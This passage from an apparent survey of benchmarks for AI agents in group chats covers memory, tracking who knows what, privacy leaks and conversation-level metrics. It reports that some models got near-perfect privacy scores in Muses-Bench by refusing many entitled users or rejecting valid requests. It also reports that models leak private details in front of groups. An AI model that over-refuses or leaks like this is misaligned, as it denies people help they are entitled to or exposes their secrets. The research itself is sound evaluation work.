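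Scores also depend on the models that build the memory and answer from it. HippoRAG scored 39.7% on GroupMemBench in the original study but 27.1% here. SpeakerMem-R1 beat BM25 on GroupMemBench by 47.9% to 44.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but scored lower than BM25 with GPT-5.6-luna. Of SpeakerMem-R1's three headline scores (47.9%, 69.2% and 61.9%), the 69.2% on SocialMemBench comes from a run without an extra search step that the other two runs included. With that step, the SocialMemBench score was 64.9%.

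GPT-5.6-luna did best on SocialMemBench when it read the whole conversation. This is unsurprising because the chats average under 7,000 tokens, so they have little need for a memory system. GroupMemBench's histories run to millions of tokens, so finding the right message is a much larger part of that test.

### Real group chats

Models wrote the conversations for all five benchmarks. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Assistant, Many Memories*, instead used 80,299 messages from 50 real Chinese group chats that already included an assistant. Their benchmark, GroupAssistBench, has 2,395 test cases. Some require recalling a fact from the chat history, and others require using the history to help with a request. In one chat, nine people planning a trip agree to leave on 1 May, then move the date to 30 April. A member then asks the assistant to post a reminder about tickets and costs. A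 good reminder uses the new date and counts all nine travellers, though the member mentions neither in the request.

The researchers kept a member's request only if the chat's history improved the answer. This filter selects requests that depend on memory, whereas GroupMemBench's selects for failure. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.6-terra wrote the answers in every row.

| What the model works from | Recalling facts | Using facts to help | Using facts when earlier ones conflict |
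|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.570 | 0.431 | 0.303 |
| BM25 | 0.539 | 0.370 | 0.230 |
| EverMemOS | 0.621 | 0.247 | 0.253 |
| Mem0 | 0.370 | 0.245 | 0.172 |

EverMemOS, a memory system, recalled facts better than the model did when given the whole conversation, but was much worse at using them. Every method that searched the original messages also beat every memory system at using facts. Simple search therefore does well on real chats as well as generated ones, at least when a member wants help and not just a fact. The evidence covers one application in one language. The researchers rewrote messages to remove personal details and wrote some of the test questions.

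To see why recall didn't lead to use, Hu and colleagues followed 497 facts that appeared both in a direct question and in a request for help from the same group. Six memory systems recalled 21% to 27% of these facts but failed to use them, compared with 11% to 16% for models that had the whole conversation. In about a third of the memory systems' failures, the system had not fetched the fact. Four of the six systems fetched at least 84% of those missing facts when a question named them directly. A member who asks for a reminder about tickets doesn't mention that the date has changed, so a system that searches by the wording of the request can easily miss the change.

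## Judging what each listener knows and may be told

An agent can remember everything people have said in a group and still overlook that somebody wasn't there to hear it. Suppose a fourth friend, Ana, joins the Porto chat, and everyone agrees to meet at the airport at five. Ana then leaves the chat for a day, and while she is away the others move the meeting to four. When she rejoins, her app shows none of the messages she missed. If the agent writes "see you all at the agreed time", three people will arrive at four and Ana at five.

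Now suppose that Ruth, Omar and Kasia each tell Ana about the change in a private message, without mentioning it to one another. All four friends know the new time, and any two of them have it as common ground. The group still doesn't, because Ruth doesn't know that Omar and Kasia know that Ana knows. A fact can therefore be common ground for every pair in a group without being common ground for the group. The agent hasn't seen the private messages, so it should assume that Ana doesn't know. Writing "we're now meeting at four" in the chat would tell Ana the time and make it common ground for everyone.

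Testers can construct cases in which the messages each person received determine what that person should believe. In an example from *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), A, B and C agree in a group conversation that they are all free at 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00. B then tells only A that 14:00 no longer works, and C tells only A that 15:00 no longer works. If a tester asks each of them for the earliest time that suits everyone, A should say 16:00, B 15:00 and C 14:00.

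### People who leave and come back

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, turned this situation into a benchmark. A language model wrote 256 small-talk conversations in which characters leave and return, and crowdworkers checked them. In one, Kailey goes for a coffee, and while she is away the others learn that Linda's dog is a golden retriever. Six types of question then test whether a model knows what Kailey missed:

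- What breed would Kailey think the dog is, in the model's own words?
- The same question, with two answers to choose from.
- Which characters could say what breed the dog is?
- The same question about one character at a time, answered yes or no.
- Which characters know that the dog is a golden retriever?
- The same question about one character at a time, answered yes or no.

All six question types depend on who was present, so a model that has worked this out should get them all right. Kim and colleagues say a model that answers only some correctly has an "illusory" theory of mind, meaning it only appears to reason about other people's beliefs. Their main score leaves out the free-form question and gives credit only if a model answers all the other types correctly for the same fact.

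People answered every question about a fact correctly for 28 of 32 facts (87.5%). GPT-4, told to think step by step, did so for 26.6% in June 2023 and 14.8% that October, and the other models tested without training on the benchmark stayed below 4%. GPT-4 did far better on the yes-or-no questions alone, with F-scores of 86% and 90% in June. A joint score can be much lower than the scores on its parts. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of five unrelated questions would get all five right only 59% of the time. The comparison also slightly favours people, because they answered three types of question and the models answered five.

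When models listed who knew a fact, they more often wrongly included someone who had been away than omitted someone who had been present. In the Porto chat, the first mistake would be assuming that Ana knows about the new time.

Some of the difficulty may come from the benchmark's questions. *Mind Your Theory* (2024) points out that some ask what a character believes, which contradicts the correct answer that the character has no belief. The benchmark also contains no deception, and its characters know nothing about each other beforehand, unlike friends or colleagues.

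Newer models do better on FANToM, but it is still hard for them. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) uses scores from an earlier study to report that reasoning models beat most others on it. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on 64 of the conversations, and none scored above 62%. In *Social World Models* (2025), having models first write out what each person knew and believed improved results for 30 of 35 combinations of model and task, and FANToM was one of the two benchmarks with the largest average gains.

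The most recent figures come from *ABACUS* (2026), which tests models with two questions about the same person on each of three topics: access to a fact, ability to answer a question about it, and beliefs. A Kimi reasoning model got both questions right about 50% of the time on access and on ability to answer, and 70% of the time on beliefs. It got all six right in 35% of cases, which isn't comparable with GPT-4's 26.6% because the two studies combine different questions. The results also don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

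FANToM tests only whether a model can report what a character knows. *EnactToM* (2026) cites research in which language models tracked beliefs correctly but failed to act on them. An agent could correctly answer every question about what Ana missed while she was absent and still tell her to come at the agreed time without saying when that is.

### What the agent may say in front of whom

Ana's case is about telling someone too little, but an agent can also tell people too much. The usual framework for deciding what is too much is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the view that privacy holds when information flows according to the norms of its social context. The norms that apply are those of the setting in which someone shared the information. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor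 expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer.

A message to a group is proper only if it is proper for each person present:

may say to the group = may say to Ruth ∩ may say to Omar ∩ may say to Kasia

The symbol ∩ means the items that two sets have in common. Suppose the agent knows four things. Omar has posted his landing time in the chat. Ruth has told Omar and the agent that she has a job interview in Porto. Omar has told only the agent that he may bring his new girlfriend, and Kasia has told only the agent that she is short of money.

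| What the agent knows | May tell Ruth | May tell Omar | May tell Kasia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's landing time | yes | yes | yes |
| Ruth's interview | yes | yes | no |
| Omar's girlfriend | no | yes | no |
| Kasia's money | no | no | yes |

The agent may mention three of these things to Omar alone, two to Omar and Ruth together, and one to all three friends. Adding a listener can shorten the list of what the agent may mention or leave it unchanged. The list grows only if someone makes another fact shareable, for instance if Kasia herself tells the others that she is broke.

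Ruzzetti and colleagues describe the agent's task as a grid of recipients and private facts, where a single mistake is a leak. If an agent had an independent 2% chance of misjudging each cell, it would have a 32% chance of making at least one mistake about a given fact in a group with 19 colleagues (1 − 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.32). This probably exaggerates the effect of group size, because its mistakes about the same fact aren't independent. For example, an agent that recognises a health problem as private will usually withhold it from everyone.

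### Leaks in a workplace chat

MuPPET has the agent speak for one person in a chat among 20 colleagues. The agent has notes on that person's earlier conversations, and the notes mix private information with practical constraints. A colleague then asks an ordinary question that a careless agent would answer by revealing too much. In one of the 562 cases, the agent speaks for Daniel, whose health condition makes regular weekend work difficult, and a colleague asks who can take the weekend shift. A good reply would say that Daniel can't commit to weekends but can help during the week, without giving the reason. Other cases involve pregnancy, visa status, burnout or debt.

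An LLM judge reads the notes and the reply and records a leak if the reply states the private information or very strongly implies it. A person who checked 103 replies from three small models agreed closely with the judge (kappa 0.87 to 0.92).

To compare groups with one-to-one conversations, Ruzzetti and colleagues gave the models the same material twice. In one prompt, only the person who had asked would see the reply, and in the other, the whole group would. Both prompts included a note about who should not learn the private information. The table shows how often four of the seven models leaked it.

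| Model | Only the person asking sees the reply | The group sees the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% |

Six of the seven models, all but Llama 3.1 8B, leaked more in the group. Part of the difference may come from the notes, which listed several people in the group version and only one in the other. All the teams had 20 members, so the study can't show whether a group of five is safer than a group of twenty.

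*AgentSocialBench* (2026) instead found that agents leaked about as much in group chats as when they mediated between two people, and concluded that multi-party settings "reshape but do not uniformly amplify privacy risks". Its groups had only three to six members, and its agents received explicit privacy policies. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

Ruzzetti and colleagues also tested two prompt-based defences. One adds strict privacy instructions, and the other, PrivacyChecker, makes the model reason about privacy in explicit steps before it replies. Each cell below shows the share of replies that leaked, then the share that used at least one helpful, non-private fact from the notes. The leak rates without a defence are higher than in the previous table because these prompts had no note about who should not learn the information.

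| Model | No defence | Strict instructions | PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% / 75% | 9% / 66% | 18% / 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% / 82% | 9% / 66% | 13% / 72% |
| Qwen3 14B | 65% / 81% | 51% / 77% | 31% / 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58% / 67% | 54% / 64% | 22% / 50% |

Strict instructions worked well on the two large models but made them noticeably less useful, and they did little for the small models. PrivacyChecker more than halved Gemini's leaks and lowered its usefulness by about one point, but it lowered Llama 3 8B's usefulness by 17 points.

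The researchers then looked for the causes of leaks by asking the models four simpler questions about 200 of the cases: who was in the conversation, who already knew the secret, whether a particular person should hear it, and whether the whole group should. They attributed each leak to the simplest question the model got wrong. Llama models mostly lost track of who was there. Gemini and GPT-5.5 mostly misjudged what the whole group should hear, or answered all four questions correctly and leaked the secret anyway. Those last cases resemble the failure that FANToM can't detect, in which a model knows something but doesn't act on it.

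### An agent that says nothing

A test that counts only leaks would give the top score to an agent that never says anything useful, so it helps to measure usefulness as well, as MuPPET does. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how much measuring both matters in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. In one part of their benchmark, Muses-Bench, the agent controls access to a resource such as a salary database. It has to answer people entitled to the information, such as an HR director, and refuse those who aren't, some of whom lie about their authority.

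| Model | Privacy (refuses the unauthorised) | Utility (serves the authorised) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had an almost perfect privacy score, but it failed many people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 did well at both protecting privacy and answering those people, so a model doesn't have to give up one for the other. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a single test at the start of a conversation would have missed some leaks.

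Yang and colleagues also reran the conversations with four older models, leaving only one person talking to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected information better without the other users (89.6 against 78.3), but the other three models protected it worse. GPT-5.2's privacy score fell from 100 to 68.1 while its utility score rose from 60.3 to 99.5, so it had achieved perfect privacy with several users by serving legitimate users less well. Each user in Muses-Bench has a private session with the agent, so these results are about several people sharing an agent, not about what it says in front of them all.

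*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discourages silence in a different way. Three to five agents, each holding different facts, have to coordinate through public and private messages, for instance to plan layoffs without revealing that an employee is on protected leave. The score is a geometric mean of how well they share what others need, ask for what they lack, obtain it quickly and avoid serious leaks. A zero on any of these makes the total zero, so an agent that kept every secret by saying nothing would get no credit.

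GPT-5 had the best result across 160 scenarios, scoring 0.62 out of 1. Asking was the weakest skill for every model. In about 80% of the cases where agents failed to obtain a needed fact, none of them had asked for it.

When GPT-4o first wrote down what each of the other participants knew and wanted, its sharing score rose from 0.44 to 0.52 and its rate of serious leaks fell from 9.2% to 1.9%. The prompt also included an instruction to check for leaks, which could explain part of the improvement. But in a separate comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.40 overall when it kept notes on the others' beliefs and 0.33 when it kept equally detailed notes on its own plans. Keeping track of what others know seems to help an agent decide what to tell them.

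### Whose request counts

People in a group can also ask the agent for incompatible things, so a test needs a rule to determine the right response. Muses-Bench uses rank, giving each user an authority level from 1 to 10. It also gives the agent an overall objective, such as the company's interests. If a chief executive tells the agent to halt development of a new model while an engineer tells it to continue and post updates on a personal blog, it should follow the executive. The agent lists the requests it accepts, and an F-score compares that list with the requests it should have accepted. If two of four requests are valid, an agent that accepts all four still gets 67%. GPT-5.2 scored lower, at 57%, mostly because it rejected valid requests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97%.

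The benchmark then uses constraints that a program can verify, such as a word limit, to check whether the agent carried out the chosen requests. Conflict between users did lower accuracy on this check, from 94% to 87% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 86% to 62% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some models may judge authority by job title instead of by the stated rule. In one variant, the most junior title usually had the highest authority, and the prompt explained that authority came from owning the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, while three other models were unaffected. Yang and colleagues describe the hierarchy as a parameter of the benchmark, not a recommendation, because an agent that simply obeyed seniority could reinforce existing power inequalities.

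In Li and Shi's *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), the agent represents one person while dealing with someone else in a separate channel, so the person it represents takes priority. The 75 cases penalise the agent both for revealing that person's secrets and for refusing their reasonable requests.

In the meeting task of Muses-Bench, a model must find a time that suits everyone who has to attend. The best model, GLM-5.3, found one in 80% of cases, and larger groups were harder. When a single organiser spoke for everyone, with the same calendars, the success rates of four older models rose by 15 to 32 points. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from keeping track of several people who each speak for themselves.

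None of these rules helps when Ruth wants the warm flat and Kasia wants the cheap one. Neither outranks the other, the agent represents both, and there may be no flat that suits them both. A test could still mark the agent wrong for booking either flat without asking, since the choice is up to the friends.

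## Measuring balance, progress and consistency over a whole conversation

A conversation can go badly even when every reply the agent gives is good. Suppose Ruth asks the agent one question after another in the Porto chat, and it answers them all promptly and correctly. After forty messages, Ruth and the agent have written thirty, Omar and Kasia have stopped reading, and nobody has booked a flat. Scoring each reply separately would miss these problems, which appear only over the whole conversation.

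Zhang and colleagues make the same point about models that write whole conversations. A model may always pick a plausible next speaker, such as somebody who has been active lately, and still let two people do all the talking. Their benchmark, MPCEval (March 2026), therefore scores the next turn and the full conversation separately:

| | Next turn | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Has someone just named this person, or have they spoken recently? | How evenly do people share the turns and the new content? |
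| Content | Does the message add something while staying on topic? | How far and how steadily does the talk move? |
| Speaker–content consistency | Does the message resemble the speaker's recent ones? | Do each speaker's messages resemble one another? |

None of the scores needs a reference answer, so they avoid the single-reference problem. They are not combined into a total. Most rely on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts. Texts with related meanings have similar embeddings.

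Many of the results come from a card puzzle that Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2021) gave to 500 groups in a text chat for *DeliData*. The group sees four cards, such as 5, 6, N and A, and has to say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 5, but people often choose A and 6. Only 11% of participants solved it alone, and 33% solved it after discussion. The groups had about three members and wrote 28 messages on average.

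### Balance

Normalised speaker entropy measures how evenly people share the turns. If pᵢ is one speaker's share and S is the number of speakers, then

normalised speaker entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ ÷ log₂ S

Dividing by log₂ S makes a perfectly even conversation score 1 whatever the size of the group. With four speakers, log₂ S is 2.

| Turns taken | Entropy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
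| 12, 12, 12, 4 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| 28, 4, 4, 4 | 1.36 | 0.68 |

The middle row could describe three friends and an agent that speaks only when it has something useful to add. The agent's restraint lowers the group's score, which would reach 1 only if the agent took a quarter of the turns. Computing the score for the people alone would avoid this penalty.

The formula also leaves out anyone who never spoke. If one of four friends never writes and the others write equally often, the score is 1, but it would be 0.79 with the silent friend included. In 100 human groups working on the same kind of puzzle, about a fifth of the participants never posted (Shao, 2026, *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*).

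Equal turns may carry unequal content, since "ok" counts as much as a paragraph. MPCEval therefore also estimates what each speaker adds. It joins the embeddings of all messages by the shortest possible network, takes the average length of the links as the conversation's spread, and repeats this without one speaker's messages. The drop in spread is that speaker's contribution Γ, or 0 if the spread doesn't fall. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes, then compares the contributions:

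Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Γᵢ − Γⱼ| ÷ (2S × Σᵢ Γᵢ)

Contributions of 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and 0 give a score of 0.45. The maximum is 0.75 with four speakers and 0.5 with two, so scores from groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable. A message far from all the others also counts as a large contribution. In the Porto chat, a joke about salami would probably add more than the vote that decided which flat to choose.

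### Progress

When a conversation has no stated goal, MPCEval measures how far it moves. With T messages, and e(u) standing for the embedding of message u,

progression distance = distance between e(first message) and e(last message) ÷ T

The published figures probably leave out the division by T. Embeddings are usually scaled so that no two are more than 2 apart, so dividing by T would limit the score of a 28-message conversation to 0.07, but the human groups scored 0.85. Without the division, the score depends only on the first and last messages. A chat that opens with "hi all" and closes with "thanks, bye" would seem to have made little progress, whatever happened in between.

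A companion score, harmonic mean progression, looks at the distance between each message and the next:

harmonic mean progression = (T − 1) ÷ Σ (1 ÷ distance to the next message)

The score favours steady movement over jumps and standstills. Steps of 1, 1, 1 and 1 score 1, while steps of 1.6, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.4 have the same average but score 0.64. But when three people reply "yes", "yes" and "agreed", the steps are tiny and the score falls, even though the group is reaching a decision.

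Neither score measures whether the movement was useful. A group that goes from "A and 6" to "A and 5" has solved the puzzle, but the two messages differ by one character, so their embeddings are probably close.

For conversations with an agenda, MPCEval has scores for reaching the goal, the share of items covered, the number of messages per item and the order of topics. An item counts as covered if the following value passes a threshold, where n is the number of relevant messages and γ a constant:

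coverage = (1 − e^(−n/γ)) × average dissimilarity between the relevant messages

If γ is 3, three friends who all say they want the second flat, in messages with an average dissimilarity of 0.1, score 0.06. Ten messages of unresolved argument with a dissimilarity of 0.5 score 0.48. The score is a reasonable check of whether a group has looked at a topic from several sides, but MPCEval also uses it to decide whether a conversation has ended in agreement. Zhang and colleagues publish no results for the agenda scores, although every DeliData group had a goal and a measured outcome.

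### Consistency with a speaker's earlier talk

To measure consistency over a whole conversation, MPCEval averages the embeddings of everything a person said and then checks how close each of their messages is to that average:

consistency of a speaker = mean similarity between each of their messages and the average of all their messages

The score is meant to catch a speaker who drifts out of role, such as an accountant who suddenly starts giving medical advice. But it measures whether a speaker stays on the same topic, not whether their opinions are consistent. If Kasia calls the first flat "much too expensive" and later "a real bargain", she contradicts herself but would probably still score well, because both messages are about the price of a flat. A speaker who repeats the same sentence throughout the conversation gets a perfect score of 1.

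### People against models

Zhang and colleagues had six models write DeliData conversations from scratch, given the task and a list of speakers. Four of the models also continued workplace chats from the messaging platform Tanka, which averaged about nine speakers and 163 messages. The models included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations old by late 2026, so the results may not hold for current models.

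| | Puzzle: people | Puzzle: models | Workplace: people | Workplace: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised speaker entropy | 0.96 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77–0.82 |
| Gini of contributions | 0.25 | 0.37–0.45 | 0.67 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Progression distance | 0.85 | 1.13–1.65 | 0.55 | 0.47–0.57 |
| Harmonic mean progression | 0.87 | 0.81–1.02 | 0.80 | 0.59–0.74 |
| Consistency | 0.53 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.72 | 0.80–0.84 |

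Zhang and colleagues conclude that human conversation is not a universal gold standard, and that people and models have different strengths. They also describe the models' conversations as moving more strongly and steadily, but the table only partly supports this. Three of the six models moved less steadily than people on the puzzle, as did all four models in the workplace chats. People spread new content more evenly than the models did on the puzzle, but less evenly in the workplace chats.

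The largest gap is in consistency, 0.53 against 0.86 to 0.95, and it may come mostly from how many messages each person wrote. Someone who speaks once scores 1, because their only message is also their average. If every pair of a person's messages has a similarity of 0.2, the score is 0.77 with two messages and 0.54 with nine, which is about how many each DeliData member wrote.

The generated conversations seem to have been very short. MPCEval records how close each speaker's most typical message is to the average of their messages. For Llama 3.3, this figure and the overall consistency are both 0.915. They normally match only if nobody has more than two messages, because two messages are equally close to their average. Llama 3.3 also scored an entropy of exactly 0.960 in every conversation, the value for three speakers taking two, two and one turns. If the people in DeliData had talked as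 they did but stopped after five messages, they would have scored about 0.85 on consistency, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.86. Length can't explain Qwen's 0.95, so some models probably do repeat themselves more than people.

The gap is smaller in the workplace chats. MPCEval defines the score for a continued chat to include the human history as well as the continuation, so some of the models' consistency there may come from messages people wrote. When only the next message was scored, people were about as consistent as the models, with an average similarity of 0.33 to the speaker's recent messages, compared with 0.30 to 0.42 for the models.

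Later results with these measures are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues say that Tanka AI, which helped build MPCEval, is adding the benchmark to its own evaluations. The survey *Beyond Dyadic Dialogue*, from June 2026, lists MPCEval but reports no new results from it.

### One reply under several scores

To compare their next-turn scores with older ones, Zhang and colleagues use a message from a puzzle discussion. Tiger has suggested turning over all the odd and even numbers, and Ox's actual reply was "hm why the odd numbers". The reply a model wrote for Ox correctly explains that the group needs to turn over only A and 5.

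| Score | Model's reply | Person's reply |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, compared with the person's reply | 0.006 | – |
| G-Eval, engagement | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| MPCEval, novelty of wording | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| MPCEval, fit with preceding kinds of message | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| MPCEval, topic expansion | 0.52 | 0.00 |

The model's correct answer scores close to zero on BLEU because it is compared with a single reference, and its BERTScore is also low, according to Zhang and colleagues. G-Eval, which uses a language model to rate text, gives the model's reply a much higher rating than the reference. Zhang and colleagues count this as a mistake because they find the two replies about equally novel and relevant. But the model's reply solves the puzzle and explains why, so a higher rating is defensible, even though LLM judges have biases.

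Two of MPCEval's own scores for the person's question are zero, which is harder to defend. The question asks Tiger to explain an idea, and asking helps the group if the idea is wrong. Karadzhov and colleagues found that messages prompting others to discuss or explain were slightly more common in groups that found the answer when no member knew it at the start (17.3% of messages) than in groups where somebody did (14.4%). A single example can't show how often any of these scores is wrong.

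Averages can hide similar problems. Zhang and colleagues score topic expansion from 0 (redundant) to 1 (off-topic), with 0.5 as ideal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average is exactly 0.5, the best of any model, but its standard deviation is 0.497, which is possible only if nearly every message scored close to 0 or 1. By the benchmark's standard, about half the model's messages were redundant and the other half off-topic.

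Zhang and colleagues also report that people rely more than models on implicit cues for taking turns. Somebody had recently named the next speaker in 22% of cases in the human conversations, compared with an average of 32% for the models. Their score for implicit cues is higher the more recently the next speaker took part, and it leaves out the person who has just spoken. It was 0.30 for people and 0.19 for models. With the settings in their example, the score is 0.6 for whoever spoke just before that person and 0.24 for whoever spoke one turn earlier.

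These figures probably come from only 18 conversations, since every published naming rate is a multiple of 1/18. The human rate is 4 in 18 and the models' rates are 5 to 7 in 18, so chance could account for the difference. On 1,774 conversations from Chinese television scripts, people again had the highest implicit-cue score, but only by a little (0.50, against 0.44 to 0.47 for the models), and the naming rates hardly differed. A high score also doesn't show that anyone used a cue, because two people who keep answering each other while a third waits would score highly.

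### Whether the scores track what people value

Zhang and colleagues call speaker entropy a descriptive signal to interpret in context, and they leave controlled comparison with human ratings to future work. A descriptive measure shows how a conversation went, but using it to judge quality requires evidence that higher or lower values are better for somebody.

*Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) keeps this distinction more strictly. It compares 199 remarks by human project managers with what Llama 3.1 8B wrote at the same points. The model's remarks diverged more from the topic, while the managers' were further from the context in meaning. For each measure, the study lists a conclusion that the results don't support, such as that topic divergence shows creativity or that semantic distance shows general superiority. The model's remarks were also longer, at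 38.5 words against 23.5, which affects any score that depends on length.

*Time is On My Side* (Zhang, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) provides some evidence on balance from 1,594 video chats in which two strangers talked for about 25 minutes and then rated their enjoyment. In the most balanced quarter of the chats, 31.8% of people gave the top rating of 9, compared with 25.3% in the least balanced quarter. As the imbalance grew, enjoyment fell more for the person who talked less. Some quieter speakers complained that they couldn't get a word in, while others were happy to listen to good stories.

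The researchers then divided the chats into overlapping windows of two and a half minutes to see how each pair shared the talking time. The entropy column below is calculated from the average shares of talking time.

| Pattern | Busier speaker's share | Normalised entropy | Average enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leads for long stretches in turn | 53% | 1.00 | 7.79 |
| Quick back-and-forth | 54% | 1.00 | 7.26 |
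| One person leads throughout | 72% | 0.86 | 7.20 |

People enjoyed long alternating stretches much more than quick back-and-forth, although both have the same entropy. They enjoyed quick back-and-forth about as much as chats that one person dominated. These results come from pairs of strangers, and a group of friends might feel differently. But entropy alone is unlikely to capture how four people experience a conversation, since it misses these differences even between two.

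Balance is also a weak guide to results. Karadzhov and colleagues tried to predict which DeliData groups would improve on their members' solo answers. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a group that improved above one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Features describing whether one person dominated reached 0.61. Simple counts, such as the number of messages, did slightly better at 0.65, and the best combination of features reached 0.70. Pairs shared the talk more evenly than larger groups, but their scores rose by only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 for larger groups.

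People's preferences can differ from both. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) compared AI facilitators in live groups of three and reports that participants least liked the model whose groups took part slightly more than the others.

A measure of progress could instead depend on what a contribution does for the group. *MultiTalk* (2026) has a rubric for whether the discussion is clearer, more focused or closer to a decision after somebody speaks. This is much nearer to what people mean by progress than the distance between embeddings is. But an LLM judge has to apply the rubric, and Samanta, Shohan and colleagues note limited evidence in *Simple Agents, Biased Judges* that such judges share people's preferences in social conversation.

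To validate any of these measures, researchers would need to collect ratings privately from every participant, along with the group's result if there is one. The measure would then have to predict the ratings of new groups better than message counts alone do.

Editing existing conversations would be an easier test. If a tester swaps the names on half of Ruth's and Kasia's messages, a useful consistency score should fall. If the tester only cuts the conversation short, the score should stay about the same, but the current score would probably change. A progress score should change if the tester changes a group's final answer from "A and 5" to "A and 6". Testing whether better balance makes people happier would require an experiment in which an agent invites quieter members to speak in some groups and not in others.

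## Language models as judges and as simulated participants

The best evidence on how a group conversation went comes from the people in it, but it is expensive to collect. For PITCH, Wang and colleagues paid each participant $35 per session and had to bring several people together at the same time for every conversation. A language model can stand in for people as a judge, which reads a conversation and scores it, or as a simulated participant, which plays a member of the group so that the agent under test has somebody to talk to.

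Using language models as judges or simulated participants makes much larger tests affordable. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared mediating agents across 360 simulated negotiations. With human participants, paying three people $15 an hour for two hours per negotiation would alone have cost over $32,000.

### How far judges agree with people

Samanta and colleagues tested judges on conversations like those between friends. Six language models wrote conversations on ten topics, from recipes to planning an imaginary heist. Each conversation had three speakers and 12 turns, and the prompt asked for at most 20 words per turn. Eight graduate students and three LLM judges read pairs of conversations on the same topic and chose the better one or called a tie.

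| Who is compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.29 |
| People and an LLM judge | 0.11 to 0.18 |
| Two LLM judges | 0.68 |

The study reports 319 comparisons, which is probably the number of individual human judgments. Six models make 15 pairings, so ten topics give only 150 pairs of conversations. The judges' rates of agreement with people (46.0%, 47.3% and 49.3%) also match whole-number counts out of 150.

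People called a tie 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 never did, and Llama 3.3 did so once, although they were instructed to consider a tie when the conversations were close. The lack of ties explains only part of the gap, because a judge that never called a tie but agreed with people on every other pair would still have had a kappa of about 0.65. On the pairs where people did have a preference, the judges picked the same winner roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

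The next table shows how often each model's conversations won and the average length of its turns in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Writer | Tokens per turn | People | Llama 3.3 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31 | 44% | 86% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 44% | 66% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23 | 46% | 52% | 12% | 42% |
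| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 46% | 40% | 84% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 36% | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 18 | 18% | 18% | 14% | 20% |

The human column isn't quite comparable with the judges' columns, because a tie in it counts as a win for neither side. The judges' columns average 50%, and the human column averages 39%. If GPT-5.1 had the usual share of ties, counting each as half a win would raise its human score to about 55%, still far below its 86% to 100% from the judges.

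Samanta and colleagues attribute much of the difference to length. Across the six writers, turn length explains 51% to 94% of the variation in the win rates each judge gave, even though the judges were instructed not to be swayed by it. For the human win rates, the figure is 40%, but it falls to 8% without Qwen, which wrote the shortest turns and which everyone disliked. The researchers acknowledge that six writers are too few to separate length from other habits of style.

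### One new speaker and a scrambled transcript

GPT-5.1 might have won only because it wrote better conversations. To check this, Samanta and colleagues replaced one of three Llama speakers with GPT-5.1 and kept the topics and personas the same. They compared this mixed group with an all-Llama group and an all-GPT-5.1 group.

| Comparison | Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed group against three Llama speakers | Mixed group won 10–0 with each judge | 37.5% mixed, 33.3% Llama, 29.2% tie |
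| Mixed group against three GPT-5.1 speakers | GPT-5.1 group won 10–0 with each judge | 38.1% mixed, 38.1% GPT-5.1, 23.8% tie |

The model judges unanimously ranked the conversations by how many of the speakers were GPT-5.1, while people had no clear preference. The human percentages are consistent with samples of 24 and 21 judgments, which are too small to rule out a mild preference, but people were clearly not unanimous.

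The other test matters more for group conversation because it concerns the order of turns, which a test of turn-taking has to measure. The researchers put the turns of GPT-5.1's conversations in random order, so an answer could come before its question. In the Porto chat, for example, Ruth might write "found it, runs till one" before Omar has asked about the metro. On all ten topics, both judges preferred the scrambled conversations to orderly ones written by Qwen 3 30B. They either missed the broken order or thought it unimportant.

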